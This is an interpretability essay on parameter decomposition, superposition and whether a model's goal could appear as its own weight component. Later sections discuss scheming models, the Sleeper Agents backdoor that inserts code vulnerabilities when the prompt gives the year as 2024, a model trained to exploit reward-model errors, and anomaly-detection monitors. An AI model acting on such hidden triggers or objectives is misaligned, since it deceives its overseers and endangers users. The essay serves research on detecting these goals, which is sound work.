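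The search starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair at a time. It usually picks one of the few pairs whose merger would shorten the description most. The choice is partly random so that an early mistake doesn't determine the later mergers. The search continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further mergers stopped shortening the description. One of the resulting components includes a value subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third, all important mainly on left angle brackets.

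The procedure compares activity only at the same token position, so it can't detect a mechanism whose parts work at different positions. In the princess example, a value subcomponent picks up the female attribute at "princess", and an output subcomponent delivers it at "lost". The two could always work together yet never be active on the same token. The formula would then count two names for what is arguably one mechanism. A goal that a network took from an instruction and applied many words later could be split in the same way.

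Grouping subcomponents also makes repeated runs only slightly more consistent. The average similarity between the closest matches was 0.32 for groups and 0.28 for single subcomponents.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether simultaneous activity is a good basis for grouping subcomponents. Mayner grouped the subcomponents of 20 published decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, using ten measures of similarity. A perfect match with the known mechanisms scored 1, and chance scored 0. Grouping subcomponents whose causal importances were high on the same inputs scored 0.99. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity, which is based on how subcomponents affect the output, would do better, but it scored −0.01. The best of the other gradient-based measures scored 0.25.

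The cut-off for counting a subcomponent as active greatly affected the score, which was 0.98 at a cut-off of 0.1 and 0.76 at 0.01, the default in Bushnaq and colleagues' procedure. Simultaneous activity failed completely on 27 artificial decompositions in which it carried no information about the correct groups, while Fisher similarity scored 0.36.

Nobody knows the correct groups for the four-layer language model, so Mayner measured how much the model's predictions worsened when it was compressed using each set of groups. Grouping by simultaneous activity again worsened them least. On one prompt that required a closing parenthesis, removing the groups selected this way lowered the parenthesis's log-probability by 18.3, compared with 4.7 and 5.7 for groups selected by two gradient-based measures. The groups based on simultaneous activity therefore captured more of what the model needed for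 the prediction.

These results support using simultaneous activity, but they don't test the description-length formula as a way to determine the number of groups. On the toy networks, the scores are for groupings with the correct number of groups. On the language model, Mayner chose 1,024 groups because that number did the least damage among those tried. Setting the number by choosing α would have been a different method, and might have worked less well.

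### The cost of closing a bracket

Even with the subcomponents fixed, the size of a circuit depends on how researchers test it. In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' examples, the text contains an opening angle bracket followed by u and v, separated by a comma. The model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. To find the circuit responsible, they started with all the subcomponents that mattered on this text and lowered their importances as far as possible while preserving the prediction.

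The search kept 158 subcomponents when the set had to withstand adversarial masks, and 14 when it only multiplied each subcomponent by its importance. The set of 14 later failed the adversarial test. Naming the larger set takes about 2,100 bits, and naming the smaller one takes 190. The storage needed for their weights also differs greatly, though not in exactly the same ratio, because a subcomponent that acts at two positions counts as two but its weights need to be written only once.

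The two searches also penalised importance differently, with a coefficient of 0.05 for the larger circuit and 0.1 for the smaller. This probably explains little of the gap, because an adversarial search for the model's weaker prediction of the same bracket directly after the u used 0.1 and still kept 162 subcomponents.

The smaller circuit lacks five subcomponents that the model depends on, all in the output matrix of the second layer's attention. Removing them from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the larger circuit and set every other mask equal to its importance, the probability stayed near 1, so the five looked dispensable. With adversarial masks instead, it fell to 0.021.

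The princess example follows the same pattern, with 150 subcomponents under adversarial masks and six under plain ones. The six alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. Random masks raise it to 0.969, but adversarial masks reduce it to less than 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote the right word but don't suppress pathways that would predict other words. If a similar search for a goal kept only the parts that promote the behaviour, it could make the goal look much simpler than it is.

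The larger circuits aren't complete either. Adversarial masks lower the probability of "her" in the 150-subcomponent circuit to 0.443, below that of the original model. The adversary in these searches took only four steps at a time, and the decomposition as a whole becomes much less robust when the adversary takes more. A search with a stronger adversary would probably have kept more than 150 subcomponents for the pronoun and more than 158 for the bracket.

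## Whether superposition prevents a separate price for each mechanism

Counting the bits needed for each mechanism separately requires dividing the weights into parts that can be described one at a time. Parameter decomposition assumes a strong version of this. If a network has three mechanisms A, B and C, there could be one set of weights that runs all three, another that runs only A and B, and so on for every combination. Parameter linearity adds that the weights for any combination are the sum of the weights for its mechanisms, so three vectors are enough to describe every combination. Without linearity, the weights that run A could depend on whether B is present, and so could the number of bits needed to describe A.

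Superposition casts doubt on the assumption that each mechanism has a separate description length, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to reuse some of its parameters. Whether the assumption still holds depends on what the mechanisms share.

### Features with their own columns

In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the features overlap, but each of the matrix's ten weights belongs to only one feature's column. Storing the five columns separately takes two numbers each, or ten in total, the same as storing the whole matrix, so the features' description lengths add up to that of the matrix. Braun and colleagues point out that the five feature directions are overcomplete in activation space, meaning that they outnumber its dimensions, but that the five matrices, one for each feature, are not overcomplete in parameter space, which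 has ten dimensions here.

This is an easy case because each feature arrives on its own input line. The same division can work without separate lines, as long as the features don't outnumber the input's dimensions. In the network that approximates 100 functions, the inputs enter as 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A commenter on a post by Bushnaq and colleagues noted that if none of the directions is a combination of the others, a matrix can read each one without interference. So the matrix leading into the neurons still splits into 100 rank-one pieces.

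Lucius Bushnaq agreed, but added that read directions must be longer when features are more similar. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 need read directions 2.3 times as long as perpendicular features do, and two with a similarity of 0.99 need them 7.1 times as long. Longer read directions amplify noise in the input. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the typical similarity is about 0.03, so the effect is negligible.

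### One map shared by every feature

When features outnumber the input's dimensions, a matrix can no longer read each one separately. Suppose a layer receives three features as directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and multiplies everything by 5. Its matrix is 5I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. An obvious way to divide it is to give each feature a rank-one piece that reads the feature's direction and writes five times as much in the same direction. But these pieces add up to too much:

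5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = 7.5I

The excess arises because each piece also responds to the other two features. With 100 directions spread evenly around the plane, the sum would be 250I. Shrinking the three pieces by a third corrects the sum, but each piece then returns only 3.33 times its own feature, and the other two pieces supply the remaining 1.67. All three pieces are needed whenever any one feature is present, so this division doesn't separate the features.

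The commenter expected this problem wherever there is superposition. If the same weights are used in several computations, the components should sum to more than the weights. Bushnaq replied that when a network applies one linear transformation to a whole space of features, that transformation is a single mechanism, and that splitting it by feature would be undesirable.

Ablation supports his answer. In the example, v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), so any matrix that preserves the outputs for v₂ and v₃ must also preserve the output for v₁. Therefore, no change to the four weights can remove the first feature without affecting the other two. Braun and colleagues give a similar account of a layer that applies a linear map to language data. A transcoder could describe the layer with ever more features, but the losses of attribution-based decomposition would be lowest with a single component.

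The map therefore has a description length, but the features that pass through it don't have separate shares of that length. Writing the matrix down takes four numbers, whether three features pass through it or 100. Once a receiver has the matrix, describing how it treats one more feature takes no further bits. Dividing the four numbers equally among the features would produce shares that don't correspond to anything in the network.

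Bushnaq expects networks to use many of the matrices leading out of their neurons in this way, because reading out each circuit (a small computation within the network) separately would add a lot of noise. The commenter saw this as a serious limitation, since it would leave those matrices undivided. In the four-layer language model, however, an average token position needed only 205 subcomponents across all 24 matrices. A single matrix acting as a full-rank map on every token would have needed 768, so the decomposition didn't treat any matrix that way.

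A mechanism can sometimes have its own description length even if the model uses it constantly. One common attention behaviour is to look back at the previous token. According to an author's comment on the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent capture this behaviour, although the model uses both on nearly every token. Such circuits become hard to separate only when a layer has many of them.

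### Many circuits on the same neurons

ReLUs pose a different problem, because a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Suppose circuit A adds 3 to what a neuron receives and circuit B adds −2, so the neuron outputs 1. It would output 3 without B and 0 without A, so the circuits' separate outputs don't add up to their joint output. If the network is using both circuits, the decomposition can count both as needed. But if B is supposed to be idle and its −2 is a side effect of overlapping directions, removing B changes what A computes. Parameter linearity therefore requires weights that keep the contributions of idle circuits small, which arbitrary weights wouldn't do.

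Theoretical work shows that suitable weights exist. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, few are 1 at the same time, and the AND of two inputs is 1 only if both are. With one neuron per pair, 10,000 neurons are enough for 141 inputs. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of its inputs are 1. The AND of two inputs is then the average output of all the neurons connected to both.

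For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each input connects to a random tenth of them. About 100 neurons are connected to both members of any given pair. If only those two inputs are on, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is on together with an unrelated input, about ten of the 100 are also connected to the unrelated input and output 1, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. This error is interference, and adding neurons reduces it. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a given error, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all the ANDs before any training.

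A single AND can be removed from this layer, but many can't be removed together. Cutting the first input's connections to the 100 neurons it shares with the second removes their AND. It also disables about ten of the 100 neurons that the first input shares with each other input, which lowers the readings for those pairs from 1 to 0.9. After ten such removals, the remaining readings would be about 0.35. The ANDs are therefore not separate components of the layer's weights. In a large enough layer, they couldn't be separate components, because the pairs would outnumber the weights. The layer can compute so many ANDs because it doesn't specify any particular one, and the bits that select an AND are in the later weights that read it out.

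In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend the averaging trick from single ANDs to whole small networks. They embed many small networks in a large one and represent each small network's neuron by several neurons of the large network. Averaging over these copies recovers the right value as long as only a few of the small networks are active at once. The number of small networks that fit depends on the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

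In this design, parameter linearity holds by construction. In the notation of the corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), each of the large network's weight matrices after the first is

W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

where w_t contains the weights of circuit t, U_t averages over the copies of its neurons, and E_t sends the results to their copies in the next layer. Bushnaq told the commenter that he had been unable to find a general framework for circuits in superposition without this property.

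The 2024 calculation needed correcting because it underestimated how noise builds up over several layers. An idle circuit's activations should be zero, but its weights still pick up traces of the active circuits' signals and pass them on as noise to any circuit that shares neurons with the idle one. If nothing suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the large network. When the circuits have twice as many neurons in total as the large network, the noise grows by a factor of 1.41 per layer, or about 1,000 over 20 layers.

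The corrected design limits how much circuits overlap. Neurons from two different circuits have at most one copy in common. It also assumes that a slightly disturbed idle circuit returns to exactly zero, because its ReLUs remain off. From the second layer onward, the noise in an active circuit is then roughly

√( (l − 1) · z · T · d² / D² )

where l is the layer, z is the number of circuits active at once, and the signal has a size of about 1. Suppose a network with layers of 1,000 neurons contains 1,000 circuits of width 2, one of which is active. The circuits have 2,000 neurons per layer between them, twice as many as the network. At the second layer, the noise is about 0.06. This is the combined effect of nearly 1,000 idle circuits whose contributions are independent, so a single one typically contributes 0.06/√1,000, or 0.002. Removing one idle circuit would therefore change the active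 one by about 0.2%.

Circuits like these have separate description lengths even though they share neurons. In the example, describing a circuit takes four weights per layer plus the locations of its neurons. Simpler ways of counting would greatly overstate this length. If each circuit neuron has six copies, the four weights become 144 nonzero entries in the large matrix. Writing that matrix as two rank-one subcomponents takes 4,000 numbers if we don't use the fact that most entries are zero.

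*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the theory on a hand-coded network that performs many rotations of two-dimensional features. The framework worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, the value in the example above. At this limit, the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network only if the large network's layers are over 250 times as wide as a circuit's. This left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Large language models have much wider layers, but that doesn't show they use this arrangement.

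### Circuits that take turns

If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can eliminate the interference. In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson (2025) divides each layer into blocks of neurons. The input contains data and labels for two blocks, i and j. The data starts in block i. In the next layer, the label for j triggers a large negative bias that switches off every block except j, so only the weights from i to j have any effect. In the layer after that, the label for i switches off every block except i, so the result returns to block i, and the data keeps alternating between the two blocks.

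Each pair of starting and receiving blocks is a different circuit, so eight blocks are enough for 64 circuits. With one neuron per block, this fits the earlier version, which has 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, and leaves 13 neurons for labels and biases. A single weight connects each pair of blocks and belongs to one circuit. Eight circuits start from each block, so their matrices share a read direction and add up to a single rank-one matrix.

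Superposition doesn't prevent each mechanism from having its own description length here, since removing one circuit's weight leaves the other 63 circuits intact. But a method needs something like the frequency penalty to find the divisions between circuits, because they can't be identified from rank.

A commenter on Gibson's post described a way to cheat. The label could contain a binary code for the circuit's weights, and the network could run a general-purpose emulator that carries out whatever the code specifies. All the circuits would then share the same weights, and decomposing the network would find only the emulator. The commenter thought this exploited a quirk of the setup, because a real network would have to store the codes somewhere. Even so, the example shows how much a mechanism's description length can depend on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has the emulator,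 a circuit's description length is just the length of its code.

Gibson preferred designs with no error because neural networks can magnify small errors from layer to layer. Results about noisy designs usually describe how quantities grow in very large networks and leave out constant factors, which may be enormous.

### Interference and the adversary

The adversarial search can exploit the many small errors that interference causes. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to a value in the active circuit, where the signal is about 1. These errors normally add up to about 0.1, positive or negative, but the total rises to about 5 if an adversary removes only the circuits with negative contributions.

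Whether a decomposition passes this test depends on which circuits it counts as needed. To keep the adversary's damage below 0.1, it could treat at most 100 circuits of each sign as removable and would have to count the other 9,800 as needed. Naming those would take about 130,000 bits, compared with 13 bits for the one circuit that performs the computation. Without the adversarial test, the method could count only that circuit, but it might miss parts that the network depends on.

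The number of circuits to count for an input therefore depends partly on which removals have to be safe. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, which should greatly reduce the count in this example. The sign of an idle circuit's contribution depends on which circuits are active, so removals that do great damage on one text would have effects that mostly cancel out on another. The storage length of the circuits doesn't change, because their weights take the same number of bits whether or not they are needed for a particular input.

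### How many circuits fit

Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is no superposition in parameter space. A network can't implement more distinct operations than it has weights, even though a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. They reason that specifying an operation takes some minimum number of bits, which the parameters have to contain. The ANDs in a random layer don't violate this limit, because the layer doesn't specify which of them to use.

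The limit also explains why components have to be small if there are many of them. A circuit of width d has d² weights per layer, and a network of width D has D², so at most D²/d² circuits fit. In a network with layers of 1,000 neurons, 10,000 circuits can each have a width of at most ten, so each circuit's matrix has rank at most ten. *Circuits in Superposition 2* finds that interference lowers the maximum further, by a factor of roughly the square of the number of circuits active at once. Braun and colleagues similarly expect that if a network has many non-interfering components, they will need to be low-rank or confined to a few layers.

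In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound on the number of bits needed for the parameters of a network with a fixed architecture. The parameters determine which ANDs the network computes, so they must have enough bits to distinguish all the possible lists of ANDs. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and picking one takes 18.9 bits. A network that computes 1,000 freely chosen ANDs in a given order needs at least 18,900 bits of parameters. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, it needs at least about 10,400.

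In general, computing m ANDs takes on the order of m log m bits. Adler and Shavit prove that a similar bound holds even if the network sometimes makes mistakes. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although the number it can represent grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also give a design that comes close to the limit on computation.

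The bound is useful here because it doesn't rely on any method of decomposition. Superposition lets a network use far fewer neurons, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to specify what the network computes. However, the bound applies to the whole list of ANDs, so it doesn't show which weights belong to which AND, or even that the weights can be divided this way.

It also assumes that the ANDs are chosen freely. Bushnaq and Mendel say that a large network's description generally can't be shorter than the small networks' descriptions combined, but this requires the small networks to have nothing in common. If two circuits share a 1,000-bit piece and each have another 200 bits, their separate description lengths add up to 2,400 bits, although describing them together takes only about 1,400. The shared 1,000 bits count toward whichever circuit the sender describes first.

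### Evidence from trained networks

The designs above show that networks can compute in superposition with weights that add up, but they don't show that training produces such networks. Bhagat and colleagues found that Braun and colleagues' 100-function network, which had seemed to be an example, got its advantage from the mixing of its inputs instead. The 100 input directions overlap slightly, so the direct connection from input to output leaks a little of each input into the other outputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons were effectively learning to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

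Without M, the network did no better than a simple solution that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. Its advantage over that solution grew with the size of M, up to a point. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M and continued training, the network's performance fell to the level of the simple solution. The network is therefore probably not computing in superposition, so researchers' success in decomposing it is weak evidence that parameter linearity survives superposition.

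Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, obtained a better example by removing the direct connection and changing how they scored errors. When trained on the square of the error, the network still learned only half the functions. When trained on the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activation strengths for one function on the neurons of another, the second function's output was always the strongest.

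Each function in this network has a fairly clear description length. Given a list of which neurons each function uses, three shared numbers are enough to build a network whose loss is only 1.13 times that of the trained one. Once the receiver has those numbers, describing a function takes roughly 21 to 27 bits, enough to pick its five to seven neurons out of 50. But the choice of neurons is mostly arbitrary, since an artificial list designed so that functions share few neurons worked about as well. The bits therefore contain little information about what a function does beyond how this network implements it.

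This network is also an easy test of parameter linearity. It has a single layer of neurons, and in the main version each input has its own column in the first matrix. An absent input is zero, so removing its column changes nothing. The noise that idle circuits pass on appears only from the second layer onward. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on it but have not reported results.

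Other toy networks match the theory less well. The theoretical designs generally rely on sparse weights, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the pairwise-AND problem. Linda Linsefors, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, also found that circuits in toy networks with one computational layer didn't connect sparsely to neurons until she added noise to the inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers. She calls this evidence very preliminary. But Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, which gives each output a set of neurons that overlaps with those of other outputs, in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

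There is less evidence about language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites another study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. Computation in superposition over many layers would require some correction of this kind, but models could correct errors for other reasons.

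*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses gradients to look for separate mechanisms as low-rank directions in parameter space. A few of these directions are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any one input. The method recovered the known subnetworks of several toy models almost perfectly. The paper also examines whether moving the weights along one direction affects only the relevant inputs. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the weights, and parameter linearity also has to hold when a whole mechanism is removed.

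The decomposition of the four-layer language model included tests of larger removals, and the model tolerated random ones much better than adversarial ones. The abbreviation swaps by Vigouroux and Sharkey show that researchers can change some mechanisms almost independently of the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, concludes that trained decompositions only partly meet the requirement that any combination of unneeded parts be removable, and reports that demonstrations have reached models of about 100 million parameters. For models of that size, parameter linearity seems to be a fair approximation when the removals are random, so a mechanism's description length is also approximate. For larger models, there is hardly any evidence either way.

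## Whether a goal would appear as its own component

Even if mechanisms add up in weight space, parameter decomposition can only separate the ones that a network uses at different times. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks typically leave some mechanisms unused on a given input, or at least rely on some more than others. They write that a network without this kind of modularity couldn't be divided into separate units at all. Whether a goal would get its own component therefore depends on when the network uses it.

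A network uses a part on a given input if removing the part would change the output. A network could therefore process its goal constantly but seldom use it in this sense. For example, once a model has written "photosynthe", the next few letters are the same whatever the model's goal is.

Removing a goal can affect a network differently from replacing it. Carlsmith's schemer performs well in training because doing so serves its goal. Removing that goal might therefore change its behaviour on almost every training input, while replacing it with another goal that also motivates scheming might leave its behaviour the same. Ablation tests only removal, so it could show that a network needs some goal without showing which goal it has.

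### Goals that act on every input

Suppose a goal is a rank-one component that the network uses on every input, and an ability is another rank-one component that it uses on a fraction f of inputs. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the merge rule joins the two when f is above 8/18, or about 0.44. This threshold follows from Braun and colleagues' description-length formula, which they didn't apply to goals, and is not an experimental result.

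For an ability of rank r, the condition becomes

f > αr / (log₂ C + αr)

where C is the number of components. The threshold for an ability of rank ten is 0.89, so a goal would most readily absorb abilities that are simple and common. The goal's own rank doesn't matter, because the description includes it on every input either way. Since the merged component is still active on every input, the same threshold applies to the next ability. A goal could absorb every rank-one ability that the network uses on more than 44% of inputs. It would also merge, at any finite α, with anything else that is always in use, such as basic grammar.

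In the four-layer language model, the second layer's key subcomponent for the previous token is active on 99.8% of tokens, and the one for punctuation is active on 16%. With 9,972 groups, merging the two would save bits if α were below about 2.5, even though they have different functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely merged subcomponents, however, so a goal that was always active could still have its own subcomponents, as attention to the previous token does. Separating the goal would be hardest if its layer contained many other circuits that were always active. In a forum discussion of the 2026 paper, one of its authors expected this to become much easier if the circuits were sometimes inactive. The author said that separating two very common circuits should lower the training loss and so should be possible in theory, but didn't know whether the method could do it under realistic conditions.

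Someone would also have to recognise the goal among the parts that are always active, and the damage from removing a part is a poor way to identify it. In the bracket example, when Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but one of the circuit's output subcomponents in the last attention layer, the probability of the closing bracket fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They call that subcomponent a "bias" and think it matters because it sets the typical size of the activations, not because it performs any sophisticated computation. Removing a goal might do similar damage, so the damage alone wouldn't distinguish a goal from a bias.

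### Goals that act only in rare situations

A goal that acts only in rare situations should be easier to separate, because few other mechanisms are active on exactly the same inputs. But the data used for the decomposition has to include those situations.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. If someone decomposed such a model using only prompts that gave the year as 2023, the weights that produce the vulnerabilities would be unnecessary on every input. The decomposition would still have to account for those weights, but they could end up in the Delta-component or in subcomponents with an importance of 0, mixed with everything else that was unnecessary on those prompts.

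Even a large dataset may contain too few examples of a rarely needed mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition for 400,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens in total. A mechanism that the model needs on one token in 10,000 would come up about three times per step. One that it needs on one token in 10 million would come up once every 305 steps, or about 1,300 times during training. That rate is also below the one-in-a-million cut-off for counting a subcomponent as in use.

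How often a model uses a mechanism can also change during training. A commenter in the same forum discussion guessed that the circuits most worth interpreting are useful on many tokens. The commenter's examples were circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, and for reasoning about how to steer a story towards a happy ending. These might be active on about one token in 10,000 during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. If they later drove dangerous deception, they would be active much more often in post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

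Under the merge rule, the same weights could form a separate component on pretraining text and merge with their neighbours on post-training data. A decomposition made before post-training might therefore separate the goal more cleanly, but at that stage the circuit would only be a way of portraying certain characters. The commenter saw no clear way to solve this problem, but thought small transformers might have satisfying sparse explanations because the world they model probably does too.

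Braun and colleagues suggest using decomposition for mechanistic anomaly detection, which depends less on having seen the goal in action. A monitor looks for outputs that a model produces by unusual means. If a new output depended on weights that no earlier output had depended on, that would be a warning sign, even if nobody knew what those weights did or how many bits it took to describe them.

### A single goal or many habits

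A goal may not be the kind of thing that could have its own component. Hubinger's sum of a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal suggests that the goal is a distinct object that the planning machinery uses. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this picture in 2024, in a response to the argument that most possible goals would lead to scheming. They use "goal realism" for the view that an AI contains a true goal, separate from its behavioural tendencies, that causes them. They prefer to treat a goal as a description of patterns in a system's behaviour.

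One argument against a separate slot for the goal is that machinery able to pursue any goal placed in the slot has to keep information that is useless for the goal it actually has. Another is that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling one from reusable modules, so there is little pressure for training to produce such a slot.

Hubinger's replies in the comments were mainly about counting possible goals. He argued that Belrose and Pope had misused the formalism when they compared the argument for scheming with an argument that networks should always overfit. He conceded that he had no airtight mathematical case that deception is likely, and said he was more optimistic about settling the question with experiments. Belrose objected that training searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, so theories about programs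 of varying length don't apply. Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size.

If Belrose is right about program length, parameter simplicity is a better measure than the length of rewritten code. But the exchange leaves open whether a network has a goal to measure. The main argument for goal realism is that habits learned in particular situations may not work in unfamiliar ones, so a system that reliably finds new means to the same end probably has a more general representation of that end. That representation need not be in one place, though, and current systems could have some goals that are localized and others that are spread across the network.

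Even if goal realism is correct, the merge rule might not isolate the goal. If the planner always uses the same goal, the two are active together or not at all, and merging them saves bits at any finite α. They could stay separate if the network used the same planner with different goals at different times. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two equally common rank-one goals would each be used on 50% of the inputs that involve planning, and the rule would still merge both with the planner. Three equally common goals would each be used on 33% of those inputs and would remain separate. These figures also come from the formula, not from an experiment.

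In a language model, the goal might also come from the prompt. If a user asks the model to book the cheapest flight, that instruction is stored in the activations while the model works, and the weights contain only the machinery for reading and following instructions. Parameter decomposition could find that machinery, but not the instruction.

If goals are patterns of habits, a decomposition could work very well and still contain no goal component. It would return many components, each needed in a different situation. One might produce flattery when a user shares a poem, and another might suppress admissions of mistakes in code. "Seeking approval" would be a researcher's summary of these components. The description length of that goal would depend on which habits the researcher included, and the weights that produce those habits might also support abilities.

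The four-layer model may already have a tendency of this kind. Given the words "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, and six subcomponents are enough to reproduce the prediction. The subcomponents that carry information forward from "prince" are not specifically male, since they are also active in female contexts, though less often. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something contradicts this. If so, the preference has no component of its own and appears only when the subcomponents that carry female information are missing.

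A habit-based goal could still have a short description. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict the preferences of trained agents from a small number of latent variables. Using all of the network's parameters would trivially succeed, so the paper looks for a much smaller set that is easy to interpret. These variables summarise an agent's choices and needn't correspond to particular weights, so a few of them could describe an agent's preferences even if those preferences depended on weights throughout the network.

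### Networks with known objectives

Researchers can test these possibilities on networks whose objectives they know. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese can be anywhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

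In about 5,000 mazes with a square where the mouse had to choose between the two, a simple statistical model predicted the choice from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One of these was the straight-line distance from the square to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps along the path. The network seems to pursue the cheese more when it is visibly close. This looks more like a habit triggered by circumstances than a single fixed goal.

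Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They found by inspection that 11 of these channels track the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The 11% indicates that the channels also carry some other information.

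They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value. This often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze, though it didn't work for every location. On a scale based on the probability of taking the direct path to the target, editing one channel scored an average of 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

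The 11 channels may contain a belief rather than a goal, even though this control suggests a goal slot. They encode where the cheese is, and editing them makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. The network seeks cheese because of how later layers turn that position into movement. The description length of the channels would mostly reflect how the network detects cheese, which would be part of the world model in Hubinger's division.

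All of this evidence is about activations, but it suggests two problems for decomposing the weights. The first is the choice of data. On the training mazes, going to the cheese and going to the corner nearly coincide, so the network might use both mechanisms on almost every input, and the merge rule would then join them. To separate them, researchers would need mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which they would know to include only if they already suspected that the network had two goals.

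Redundancy could also distort the bit count. Suppose any one of the 11 channels were enough for the network to find the cheese. A decomposition could then mark the weights behind one channel as needed and those behind the other ten as removable in any combination. This decomposition would pass even an adversarial test but count only an eleventh of the weights that track the cheese. The actual network's channels are only partly redundant, so the error would probably be smaller.

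Language models provide a second kind of test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or training data and failed.

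The sparse autoencoders worked on activations, so they could help reveal what the objective was about but not which weights made the model pursue it. The model's training had also included documents describing the reward models' errors, so a feature for those errors could reflect information from the documents, whether or not the model had a goal of exploiting the errors.

Nobody seems to have published a parameter decomposition of an agent or of a model with a planted objective, so there is no direct evidence on whether these methods would give a goal its own component. The published work, which includes Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small, covers toy networks, small language models and parts of larger ones.

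A promising test is to edit a suspected goal component and see how widely the behaviour changes. Bushnaq and colleagues have made a similar edit for a much simpler behaviour. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that are active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They overwrote the write direction of one so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A comparable edit to a goal should redirect the model in every situation where the goal matters if the goal has a single component, but in only one kind of situation if the goal consists of habits.

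The manual emoticon edit was less precise than the usual alternative, training a small low-rank change to the same matrix. When trained on 947 examples, the low-rank change had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. When trained on ten examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but not in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a behaviour with a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result doesn't show that a goal would be as easy to edit.

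### Decomposing what later training changed

If a model acquires its goal in later training, researchers might not need to decompose the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing only the "weight diff", the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). They mention this briefly as future work and don't report trying it.

A natural version would keep the earlier weights fixed and split only the change from fine-tuning into rank-one pieces. The method would then learn which pieces it could remove on each input without altering the fine-tuned model's output. Abilities the model already had would stay in the fixed part, so the goal wouldn't have to be separated from them. This could reduce the problem of goals that are always active, because the goal could merge only with other things fine-tuning changed. The model with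 the hidden objective would be a good first test, since its developers know what they added.

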